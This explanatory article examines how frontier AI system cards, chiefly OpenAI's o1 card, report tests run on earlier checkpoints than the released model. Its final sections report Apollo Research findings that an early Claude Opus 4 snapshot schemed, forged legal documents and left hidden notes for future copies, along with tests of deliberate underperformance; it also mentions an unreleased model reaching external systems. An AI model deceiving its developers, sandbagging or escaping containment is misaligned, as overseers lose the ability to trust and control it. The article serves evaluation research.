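# When the Model Tested Is Not the Model Released: Checkpoints and Evidence in Frontier AI System Cards

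## What a system card reports and which model it tests

A system card is a document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what safeguards it put in place and how it judged the risk of release. System cards are often long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, runs to more than 140 pages. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking skill, responses to harmful requests, resistance to hostile instructions planted in material an AI agent reads, honesty, the model's apparent welfare, and ordinary abilities such as programming.

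A system card's cover names one product, but the test results inside can come from several versions of the model. Some versions may be weeks older than the released one, and others may lack its safeguards. Outsiders usually cannot rerun the tests on versions that the company never released, so they depend on the developer to state which version produced which result. In December 2024, there was a public dispute over which version of o1 had produced the results in OpenAI's system card for that model.

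### From training to release

A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but continues a passage more readily than it answers a question. Post-training makes the model usable by teaching it to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. It can also give the model new abilities. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to make o1 think at length before answering. Safety training also taught o1 to reason through company policy before responding to a risky request.

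Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy is a checkpoint, or snapshot, and a late one that the developer trains further before release is a near-final checkpoint. The released model is the exact set of weights that users get at launch. The deployed system is the whole product, which combines those weights with a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), tools such as web search, filters that screen requests and answers, a reasoning budget that limits the length of the model's reasoning, and the software that serves the model to users.

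Developers start testing long before the final checkpoint exists, partly to get early warning of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risk, provided for tests before, during and after training. It also called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

Scheduling also gives developers a reason to test earlier checkpoints. A developer can easily rerun an automated test on a new checkpoint, but a study with human participants takes time to recruit for, run and grade. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, spent 16 hours devising a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded the plans. Participants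 in the card's human studies generally used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic describes as "representative", but Anthropic ran its automated tests of the ability to design novel biological weapons on the final version.

Outside testers of o1 had access to various snapshots from October 2024 into early December, and OpenAI released the model on 5 December. If OpenAI had frozen the weights before testing, the launch would have been delayed by the length of the slowest study. The time pressure has since grown. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which succeeded the 2023 policy, OpenAI said that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up.

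Testers also need time for elicitation, the effort of getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training, because a hurried test can give a capable model a low score on a dangerous skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 on long computer tasks. With a basic scaffold (the program that lets a model act step by step), the checkpoint seemed weaker than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, and the checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the supplied tools correctly, and it did not treat the score as an upper bound.

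### The versions behind one name

A single product name can refer to any of these:

| Object | Weights | Safety training | Product around the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Saved partway through training | Absent or partial | Test set-up only |
| Near-final checkpoint | Saved late, with some training still to come | Largely present | Test set-up only |
| Helpful-only version | A variant trained to comply with requests | Refusal training left out or removed | Test set-up only |
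| Released model | The exact weights at launch | Complete | None |
| Deployed system | The same as the released model | Complete | System prompt, tools, filters, reasoning budget, serving software |
| Later update | Often changed | May differ from launch | May differ from launch |

Developers build helpful-only versions so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI used the term "pre-mitigation" for research versions without the safety training added for launch, and "post-mitigation" for models that included it. The o1 card adds that pre-mitigation models had "different post-training procedures" from the launched ones, so a difference in score between the two kinds of model may not come from safety training alone.

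Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products, which complicates the naming. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released that November. Mythos still refuses some requests because of its training, so it is not a helpful-only model. When refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in biology tests, Anthropic used a separate helpful-only snapshot.

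Identical weights can also give different safety results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its consumer service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. In the original edition of the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) warned more generally that performance in production might vary slightly with "system updates, final parameters, system prompt, and other factors". "Final parameters" means the weights, so the warning covered further training as well as product changes.

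A product name can also stay the same when the model changes. OpenAI launched an improved o1 under the same name on 17 December 2024, twelve days after the original. According to a footnote in the revised card, the card's contents do not apply to the improved model.

### Capability claims and safeguard claims

Developers use test results to support two kinds of safety claim. A capability claim is that the model cannot do some harmful thing, or that its ability is below a capability threshold, the level at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. A safeguard claim is that the system offered to users will refuse a harmful request or block the answer.

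Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot called Heron. It wants to claim that Heron lacks the knowledge to guide a beginner through making a certain toxin, and that the Heron app will refuse to help anyone who asks. Testers put 100 questions about the toxin to the app, and it refuses 98 of them. This is decent evidence about the app's refusals but almost no evidence about Heron's knowledge, because a model that knew every answer could refuse just as often. The testers then put the same questions to a helpful-only version of Heron, which has not been trained to refuse. It attempts all 100 and gets 15 right, far below the company's threshold of 60. This supports the claim about knowledge, provided that the helpful-only version is as skilled as the released one. The score is not evidence of how often the app refuses, because the app runs the version that was trained to refuse.

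That proviso about equal skill is a carry-over argument, which reasons that a result from one version also holds for another. The company also needs a carry-over argument for refusals if the testers measured them on a checkpoint from a month earlier, because later training can strengthen or weaken them. It can check its reasoning with a bridging test, in which it reruns part of the original tests on the released model and compares the scores.

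Both kinds of claim can appear within a single subject. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic makes a capability claim about novel biological and chemical weapons, saying that the model cannot replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. For known weapons, Anthropic instead treats Sonnet 5 as if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, and relies on safeguards such as classifiers that monitor use in real time, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic explains that where such safeguards are in place it may analyse the threshold in less detail, because less depends on whether the model has crossed it. More then depends on the safeguards, and testing the weights alone cannot show how well a separate classifier works.

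OpenAI built the distinction into its procedures in 2025. Under the revised framework, staff compile a Capabilities Report and, for models that need safeguards against severe harm, a Safeguards Report. The capability tests are meant to approximate the most a determined adversary could get from the model, so they use the highest-capability settings and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. That version may have to be a separate variant. The Safeguards Report covers the planned deployment. In it, staff might argue that refusals withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them), that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

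The distinction between capabilities and safeguards is not perfectly clean. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among possible safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own, although this is a claim about capability. Much of a typical card also concerns tendencies, such as how often a model invents facts or misleads a user. Further training can change these tendencies even when it doesn't change the model's skill, so they are best measured on the released weights.

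### The release rule OpenAI applied in 2024

In 2024, whether OpenAI could release a model depended directly on scores of this kind. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It planned to run the same tests on pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions and to rate each. If the pre-mitigation version was rated high, the company had to strengthen its security against theft of the model. OpenAI could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI (2025) still described the rule as current in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

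The step from medium to high was large. In the chemical and biological category, a medium model gave meaningful extra help to experts who wanted to make a known threat, while a high model gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course.

OpenAI could still release a model with a high pre-mitigation rating if mitigations brought the post-mitigation rating down to medium. One possible mitigation in the framework was limiting access to trusted parties. Release would then have depended on a safeguard claim, and the evidence for it would have had to come from the model with its launch protections in place. Testing a post-mitigation checkpoint would have supplied only part of that evidence, because OpenAI's deployment mitigations also included usage monitoring and enforcement against offenders,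 which are not part of the weights.

By OpenAI's account, its models of that period had not reached this point. In April 2025 the company wrote that its tests had so far shown even its most advanced models, without safeguards, to be incapable of posing severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. The 2024 releases therefore relied on capability claims, for which the age of the tested checkpoint mattered a great deal. If the developer rated a weaker checkpoint and then improved the model, the rating could stay at medium when the released version should have been rated high, and the rule would have permitted a release it was meant to prevent. The likelihood of this depends on how much the later training added to the model's capabilities.

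The 2025 framework dropped the words "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had no operational role in its work. It kept the High threshold, and a model that reaches that threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal hacking test.

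## The o1 system card of December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 as the successor to o1-preview, which it had launched in September. Its system card rated o1 medium risk overall, which allowed release. The model was rated medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. o1-preview had received the same ratings. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had settled on them after reviewing the company's preparedness evaluations, the tests of dangerous abilities that its 2023 framework called for.

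Near the start of the card's fourth chapter, on preparedness tests, OpenAI wrote that the o1 it had tested was "a near-final, post-mitigation model" (page 15). It did not date this checkpoint or describe the training that followed. The notice covered "the model tested below", so readers could not tell from it which version OpenAI had used for the refusal and jailbreak tests in the previous chapter.

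### Scores below o1-preview

On several preparedness tests, o1 did worse than the model it was replacing.

| Preparedness test | o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 13% | 25% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), ten attempts | about 24% | 37% |
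| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| BioLP-Bench (troubleshooting laboratory protocols) | 33–34% | 36% |

The hacking challenges were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI gave o1 the security tools that come with Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, and allowed it 12 attempts at each challenge, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The high-school tasks did not count toward the risk rating, so the most important drop was at collegiate level, where o1 solved about half as many challenges as o1-preview. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, and judged that o1 was still too weak at real-world hacking to count as a medium risk.

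MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The model has 24 hours to build and train a system for each one, and the score is the share of competitions in which it would have earned at least a bronze medal. OpenAI did not explain o1's lower result, though it noted that the two models scored about the same with fewer attempts.

The card also compared a finished o1-preview with an unfinished o1. OpenAI explained in a note in the persuasion chapter that the o1-preview results "in this system card" came from that model's final checkpoint, whereas an earlier card had used a near-final one. Readers would have had to combine this note with another, 13 pages away, to realise that the comparison was uneven.

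### The reaction and OpenAI's addition to the card

Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, posted on launch day that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He guessed that OpenAI might have stored the weights at too low a precision, or cut the model's thinking time to make it more usable. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Patel's post and the replies to it in his newsletter, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024).

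An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and that the released o1 should beat the checkpoint behind the MLE-bench scores. Roon added, "I am not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better". In another thread, Roon wrote that the preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the actual o1 was "better than the preview in every meaningful way". A reader objected that nobody outside OpenAI could verify this, and asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card.

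Mowshowitz had by then drafted a long commentary that treated the scores as o1's. He rewrote it, sent OpenAI the draft on the morning of 11 December, and asked which parts of the card described the full o1. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December, when he was finishing the post.

On 17 December, before it clarified the card, OpenAI (2024) announced o1-2024-12-17, "a new post-trained version" of o1 that it was releasing to software developers first and would soon put into ChatGPT. It published updated benchmark scores for developers, including 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.9% for the near-final checkpoint in the card. OpenAI did not describe the test set-up in the announcement, so the gain may not come entirely from training. Still, OpenAI evidently had time to run SWE-bench Verified, one of the card's autonomy tests, on a newer version.

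The next day, the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes published their own test results for o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had tested an early version without the full set of mitigations planned for the public, although Mowshowitz had hoped that both had been given full access to the released version. The early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the testers partly corrected by adjusting prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". However, their list of models loosely described the tested model as a version of o1 released on 5 December.

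On 19 December OpenAI added a passage headed "Scope of testing" to the card. A footnote gives this date, but the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024". In the passage, OpenAI named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and matched most of the card's tests to one or the other.

| Tests | Version named on 19 December | Related details elsewhere in the card |
|---|---|---|
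| Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination, bias | o1-dec5-release | None |
| Chain-of-thought safety | o1-dec5-release | The reported figures come from o1-preview's outputs |
| Multilingual ability | o1-dec5-release | None |
| External red teaming | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Testers used "various snapshots" from October to early December |
| Preparedness | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Some tests used research versions without launch safety training |
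| Conflicts between system, developer and user instructions | None | None |

OpenAI described the training between the two checkpoints as incremental post-training on the same base model that improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions. The company "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" but published no comparison of scores to support this. It had attributed the earlier checkpoint's low hacking scores to weaker instruction-following, which the later training improved. The released o1 would therefore probably have scored higher on the hacking challenges, though the card doesn't include enough information to estimate by how much.

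The new passage did not make clear which model was tested for the chapter on chain-of-thought safety, which concerns the reasoning that o1 writes out before it answers. OpenAI had another model look for signs of deception in the reasoning and answers produced for 100,000 artificial prompts. The card reports that this model flagged 0.17% of "o1's responses", but OpenAI also states that the responses came from o1-preview. OpenAI used o1-preview again to check whether summaries of the reasoning exposed harmful content, and argued that this check still applied because o1 used the same summarising model. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the statement that the chapter's evaluations used the 5 December release.

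External red teaming, in which outside experts probe a model for harmful behaviour, also involved various snapshots of the model. The appendix contains transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. In its commentary on these transcripts, OpenAI calls the model "o1-redteam", a label that does not appear in the scope passage.

When OpenAI announced the 17 December model, it assured developers that the new version kept "the frontier capabilities we evaluated in our o1 System Card". Two days later, it excluded that model from the card in a footnote to the scope passage.

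### Mowshowitz's charges

Mowshowitz's complaint about labelling holds for both editions. OpenAI had tested one version, called it o1, and published the results on the day it released another version called o1. The revised card makes the problem easier to see, because the columns headed "o1" refer to the released model in the refusal tables but to the near-final checkpoint in the hacking results, which OpenAI did not relabel. A reader who turns straight to a chart can still mistake the older checkpoint's score for the released model's.

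Mowshowitz overstated his case on disclosure when he asked whether OpenAI could not even find time to say in the card that it was out of date. OpenAI had put such a notice in the original edition, at the start of the chapter with the scores that surprised people. It had also written that METR, the nonprofit that tested o1 on long computer tasks, had used an earlier checkpoint.

However, the notice was not detailed enough to prevent misreadings. Patel analysed the scores as if they belonged to the released model, and Mowshowitz wrote a whole draft assuming the same. After learning of the problem, he still had to guess which version OpenAI had used in each chapter, and he often guessed wrong. He had asked the company directly, but the details he wanted came eight days later, two weeks after the launch.

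His broadest charge was that OpenAI had not tested the model it released. He opened the post by saying that o1 had no proper system card "aside from the outside red teaming reports". According to the scope passage, almost the reverse was true, since OpenAI had run its own refusal, jailbreak, hallucination and bias tests on the released model, while the outside red teamers had worked on the earlier checkpoint.

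Mowshowitz's mistake made some of his conclusions too generous to OpenAI. On the harder set of harmful requests, o1 gave a safe response 92% of the time, slightly below o1-preview's 93.4%. For requests about illegal but non-violent acts, o1 scored 86.6% and o1-preview 96.1%. Mowshowitz attributed the lack of improvement to an old checkpoint, but these were the released model's scores. He also supposed that hallucination had decreased late in training, because the reported rates did not match the praise he had heard for the full o1. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the released model had given wrong answers at the same rate as o1-preview, 44%.

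A similar question applies to StrongREJECT, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks that scores a model against the most effective tenth of the techniques tried on each prompt. In the original card, o1-preview scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.72. Mowshowitz hoped that the "real" o1 had made up the loss, but 0.72 was the real o1's score. In the revised card, OpenAI gives o1-preview 0.66 without explaining the change, so whether o1 was better or worse than its predecessor on this test depends on which o1-preview score is right.

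The charge is correct about dangerous abilities, because the Safety Advisory Group based its ratings on preparedness tests of a model that OpenAI did not release. METR and the two government institutes had also tested earlier versions, so the outside checks did not cover the released model either. OpenAI wrote that its testing included "a final sweep before model launch". Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI had repeated the preparedness tests on the final model, but he wanted the company to say so. Even if the sweep included the released weights, OpenAI reported no preparedness scores for them in either edition.

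Mowshowitz also drew the wrong conclusion from METR's results, which he found "rather scary." He presumed from their strength that METR had tested the final o1. METR later corrected him: it had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, as OpenAI had stated in the card. He had attributed the difference between METR's results and OpenAI's to OpenAI's use of a weaker, earlier checkpoint. But METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint, so the age of OpenAI's checkpoint no longer explained the difference as well.

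Mowshowitz also charged OpenAI with weak elicitation. He thought o1's preparedness scores were too low to trust, even as measurements of an inferior checkpoint. METR's experience lends this some support, because its checkpoint performed considerably better once METR adapted the scaffold. But METR used different tasks from OpenAI's, and it also cautioned against Mowshowitz's reading of its failure analysis. METR had called 70% of the failures probably spurious, which he took as a sign that large gains were close. METR replied that it used "spurious" broadly, and that in its experience with earlier models, a little effort would fix about half of such problems.

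The government testers, US AISI and UK AISI, report that an early version of o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions when given ten attempts at each, against 35% for the best comparison model. It therefore beat o1-preview, which was one of the comparison models, whereas in OpenAI's tests o1 did not beat o1-preview at hacking at any level. The challenges it solved included three in cryptography that no other model solved.

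On a separate British set of 47 challenges, o1 solved 79% of the tasks rated for technical non-experts, while the best comparison model solved 90%. On the harder "apprentice" tasks, the institutes' technical report gives 46% for both models, but the public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1 only 36%. The institutes also warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Their results make it plausible that OpenAI underestimated o1's hacking ability. But their tests and OpenAI's used different challenges and scaffolds, and possibly different checkpoints, so the results don't show how much poor elicitation contributed to any underestimate.

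Mowshowitz's last complaint, about o1 pro, is fully justified. OpenAI launched o1 pro alongside o1 as a stronger mode that uses more computing power on each answer, but neither edition of the card mentions it. OpenAI wrote that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", and it may have meant to include o1 pro. But it never listed the members of that family, and readers cannot tell from the two checkpoints it named in December whether anyone had tested o1 pro.

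### OpenAI's side

OpenAI had some reasonable answers to these charges. It had disclosed the near-final checkpoint on the first day, though briefly, and the later passage was more specific than anything Mowshowitz had worked out himself. It had also told readers to treat the preparedness results as a "lower bound for potential risks", since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers had missed.

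Mowshowitz focused on that last admission, because anyone who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound. METR agreed that this was a real difficulty, but said it affects the whole field. Testers can prove that a model can do a task by finding one prompt that works, but they can't rule out the ability however many prompts fail. They can get closer to measuring a model's full ability if they have an advantage over ordinary users, such as access to a version without refusal training or permission to train the model further. OpenAI had provided the first of these advantages in part of its work on weapons. Specialists from Signature Science, a national-security contractor, used a pre-mitigation o1 to look for help with designing new chemical and biological threats. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios medium risk, 12 low and none high.

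In the reply to the reader who wanted a revised card, the writer went further and said that progress was so fast that OpenAI now had to produce more of these cards. The writer added that the preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what they could do. Mowshowitz treats the reply as Roon's, though the text he reproduces carries no name at that point.

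This argument has some merit, because a company checking a threshold only needs to know whether its model crosses it, while a company advertising its model wants the highest score it can honestly report. If the checkpoint was far below the threshold and later training changed little, an exact score for the released model would not have altered the decision. Patel had read the card as a product comparison, and OpenAI published new benchmarks for that purpose on 17 December.

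But while an outdated low score in an advertisement hurts the seller, in a safety test it is more serious because it makes the product look less dangerous than it is. If the tests were meant to certify o1, Roon's assurance that the released model was better in every meaningful way was a reason to rerun them on that model, at least for the tasks where instruction-following had held the checkpoint back.

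The ratings were probably good enough to support the decision to release o1. Mowshowitz would not have been surprised if the model deserved a medium rating in more categories, which would still have allowed release, but he would have been surprised if it deserved a high one. He worried that the same combination of an old checkpoint and weak elicitation could one day lead to a medium rating for a model that deserved a high one.

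## How much scores move between a late checkpoint and the release

OpenAI based o1's risk ratings on a checkpoint that it then trained further, so the ratings depend on the assumption that late training changes little. A bridging test would check this, but developers rarely publish scores for both versions. The clearest public comparisons are for OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4. In these, scores on tests of skill rose or stayed level between checkpoint and release. Bad behaviour mostly became rarer, although some of it hardly changed.

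### o1-preview before and after its last training

OpenAI ran the preparedness tests for its September 2024 o1-preview card on a near-final checkpoint, as it later did for o1. For three of the tests, it also reported the final o1-preview model's score. The last column of the table comes from the December o1 card, where OpenAI reported o1-preview's results again using revised methods.

| Test | Near-final checkpoint | Final model | Final model, December card |
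|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 26.7% | 43.0% | 50% |
| Hacking challenges, collegiate level | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% | 16% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 73.1% | 81% | Different format |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 28.4% | 41.4% | 41.3% |

The model had 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. ProtocolQA has 108 multiple-choice questions about what has gone wrong in a biology procedure. The model answered each question 32 times, and OpenAI scored its most common answer.

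OpenAI called the change on each of the three tests a "nontrivial uplift", but at the start of the chapter it described "slight further improvements on several evaluations". "Slight" understates the result on SWE-bench Verified, where the final model solved nearly 50% more tasks than the near-final one.

OpenAI left its risk ratings unchanged, which was reasonable given the final scores. The final model still solved no collegiate hacking challenges and only about one in fourteen professional ones, and the high-school challenges did not count toward the rating. In biology, o1-preview already had a medium rating. OpenAI had not rated it higher because a non-expert would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon, and a few more correct answers to multiple-choice questions would not change that.

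OpenAI's tests of a pre-mitigation o1-preview, a research version without the launch safety training, also supported the ratings. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had rated that version low for cybersecurity and autonomy too. On the hacking challenges, the final model performed about as well as the pre-mitigation one. On SWE-bench Verified, the pre-mitigation model scored 38.4%, much closer to the final model's 41.4% than the near-final checkpoint's 28.4% was. So OpenAI had already rated a model that performed about as well as the released one on these two tests. This was not the case for ProtocolQA, where the pre-mitigation model scored 74.5%, only slightly above the near-final checkpoint.

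The ten-point gap on SWE-bench Verified between the pre-mitigation model and the near-final checkpoint suggests that the checkpoint had skills its score didn't reflect. OpenAI did not give a cause. Safety training may have made the model worse at following instructions or producing answers in the required format, and later training may have repaired this. The early o1 tested by US AISI and UK AISI had similar trouble with its tool calls and output. A correct bug fix written in the wrong format fails the task, so better formatting alone can raise a score. The cause makes little difference to a risk assessment, because anyone misusing the released model benefits from the improvement either way.

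These three tests probably overstate how much o1-preview changed overall. OpenAI wrote that it had noted the final model's improvements "where appropriate", so it may have left out final scores that stayed level or fell. For instance, the near-final checkpoint got 36.4% on 33 questions about molecular cloning, but OpenAI gave no score for the final model.

### How certain the gains are

With only 108 questions, a model can gain several points on ProtocolQA by luck. The usual way to allow for this is to compare the gain with its standard error, a measure of how much the gain would typically vary if the developer drew a fresh set of similar questions. For two independent samples, the calculation is:

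standard error = √(0.731 × 0.269 / 108 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 108) ≈ 0.057

The standard error is therefore about 5.7 percentage points, and the 7.9-point gain is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a difference as established. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 19, so the result is compatible with both no improvement and a very large one.

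However, the two samples were not independent, because both versions answered the same questions. Questions that were hard for one version were probably hard for the other, which makes the comparison more precise than the formula implies. A statistician would therefore look only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong.

The reported percentages correspond to 79 correct answers for the near-final checkpoint and 87 or 88 for the final model. If the final model got 87, it could have kept all 79 correct answers and added eight. If the versions were equally good, all eight changes would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time, so this would be strong evidence of improvement. But the final model could also have reached 87 by gaining 18 correct answers and losing 10, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. OpenAI published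 only the totals, so readers can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. A list of right and wrong answers for each version, without the questions themselves, would be enough to tell.

The SWE-bench result is much firmer. The final model solved about 62 more of the 477 tasks OpenAI ran than the late checkpoint did, a gain of about 13 percentage points. The standard error for independent samples is about 3 points, which gives a z-score of about 4.3. Two equally good models would almost never differ this much by chance, so o1-preview's software skills, at least as this test measures them, improved late in training.

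The hacking results are harder to judge because OpenAI used "over a hundred" challenges but did not report how many there were at each level. At high-school level, the 16-point rise would reach the usual standard for statistical significance if there were at least about 65 challenges, assuming independent samples. At professional level, a few extra solutions could account for the whole rise.

### When the test changes as well

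The December figures for o1-preview show how easily a change of method can be mistaken for a change in the model. OpenAI was testing the final checkpoint by then, so the weights should match those in the September column for the final model. Yet the collegiate score rose from zero to 25% and the professional score more than doubled. At both levels, the new method changed the score more than the last stretch of training had. At high-school level, training added 16 points and the new method added 7.

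OpenAI attributed the change to "updated evaluation methodology" and wrote that the results differed "slightly", but it did not describe the update. Both cards list the same number of attempts and the same limit on tool use. OpenAI may have fixed faulty challenges, swapped some for others or given the model a better set-up for using its tools. If a better set-up let the same weights solve a quarter of the collegiate challenges instead of none, the September test had greatly underestimated the model. But the September result might still have been sound for the original set if OpenAI had added easier challenges.

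The final model's score on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, although OpenAI described the scoring differently in December. In September, it counted a task as failed if the model produced no candidate repair within five tries, and it averaged the results over three trials. In December, it averaged the success rate over all attempts that produced a valid repair. The pre-mitigation model's score rose from 38.4% to 41.3%, level with the final model's.

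The method matters as much when comparing different models. Under the method OpenAI used in December, the near-final o1 solved 13% of collegiate challenges, down from 25% for o1-preview. Comparing o1's 13% with the zero OpenAI had reported for o1-preview in September would instead show an improvement. To measure the effect of late training, a developer therefore has to run both checkpoints through the same version of the test, with the same tools and scoring.

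### Claude Mythos Preview in simulated cyberattacks

A larger late change may have occurred in Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities whose system card Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) explains that public test results cover two versions of the model, an early internal checkpoint and the April version that Anthropic released to participants in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Epoch AI calls the April version much stronger.

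The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version and a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos. Its main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that the model has to attack in 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The earlier version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, The Decoder reported in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that test before, including the earlier version of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026).

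With only ten attempts, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would appear in more than a third of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones. The first success on Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's finding that the early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the April version was clearly ahead, make a real improvement more likely. But the size of the gain is uncertain, partly because it may depend on computing power as well as training. AISI found in its first round that results kept improving up to its limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so a fair comparison needs the same limit for both versions.

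Having two versions of Mythos Preview led to the same kind of misunderstanding as with o1. Some commentators argued that the model was not notably better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. Epoch AI considers this a fair description of the early checkpoint, on which testers had run some of the benchmarks, but it did not fit the model that Glasswing participants received. Anyone who relied on the early scores would have underestimated the released model's hacking ability, which its developer considered unusually dangerous.

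### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Later training is often meant to change a model's behaviour, so a test of an early snapshot can make the released model look worse than it is. This happened with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when it came out in May 2025. Before the release, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the wishes of its developer or user. Apollo tested an early snapshot and reported that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Among other things, the snapshot forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

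Anthropic published this advice in the system card. It believed that the findings were largely, though not entirely, due to a fault in the snapshot, which was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. Anthropic had since worked on the fault. It acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, but it expected the model's behaviour in such scenarios to be "roughly in line with other deployed models", based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. This carry-over argument allows for a change in the model, because Anthropic used different tests to predict how the old result would have changed rather than assuming that it still held.

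Apollo later ran its tests on the released model too and, with Anthropic's permission, published the comparison. In Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the results depend on how strongly the prompt emphasizes a goal. In the "strong goal nudge" setting, the prompt gives the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and adds that nothing else matters. The "no nudge" setting gives the goal without that addition. One of the seven tasks also has a version with no goal at all, which tests whether the model will deliberately underperform on questions for reasons of its own.

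Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. It schemed less on five tasks and more on one, and the confidence intervals for the overall rates did not overlap. Under a strong nudge, Apollo found no significant change overall; the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three. The released model still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, a smaller and cheaper line.

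Anthropic's prediction was therefore only partly right. The model had improved, but on these tests it was not in line with the company's Sonnet models. The results also don't fit Anthropic's explanation well. If the snapshot had schemed mainly because it obeyed its system prompt too readily, fixing this should have helped most with the most forceful prompts, but Apollo found no clear improvement there. One possible reason is that Anthropic had trained the model to resist prompts asking for harm, whereas many of Apollo's prompts set a goal that sounds good. The released model may also have behaved better because it more often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo's brief check found remarks about being tested in fewer than 1% of cases, though a model might recognise a test without saying so.

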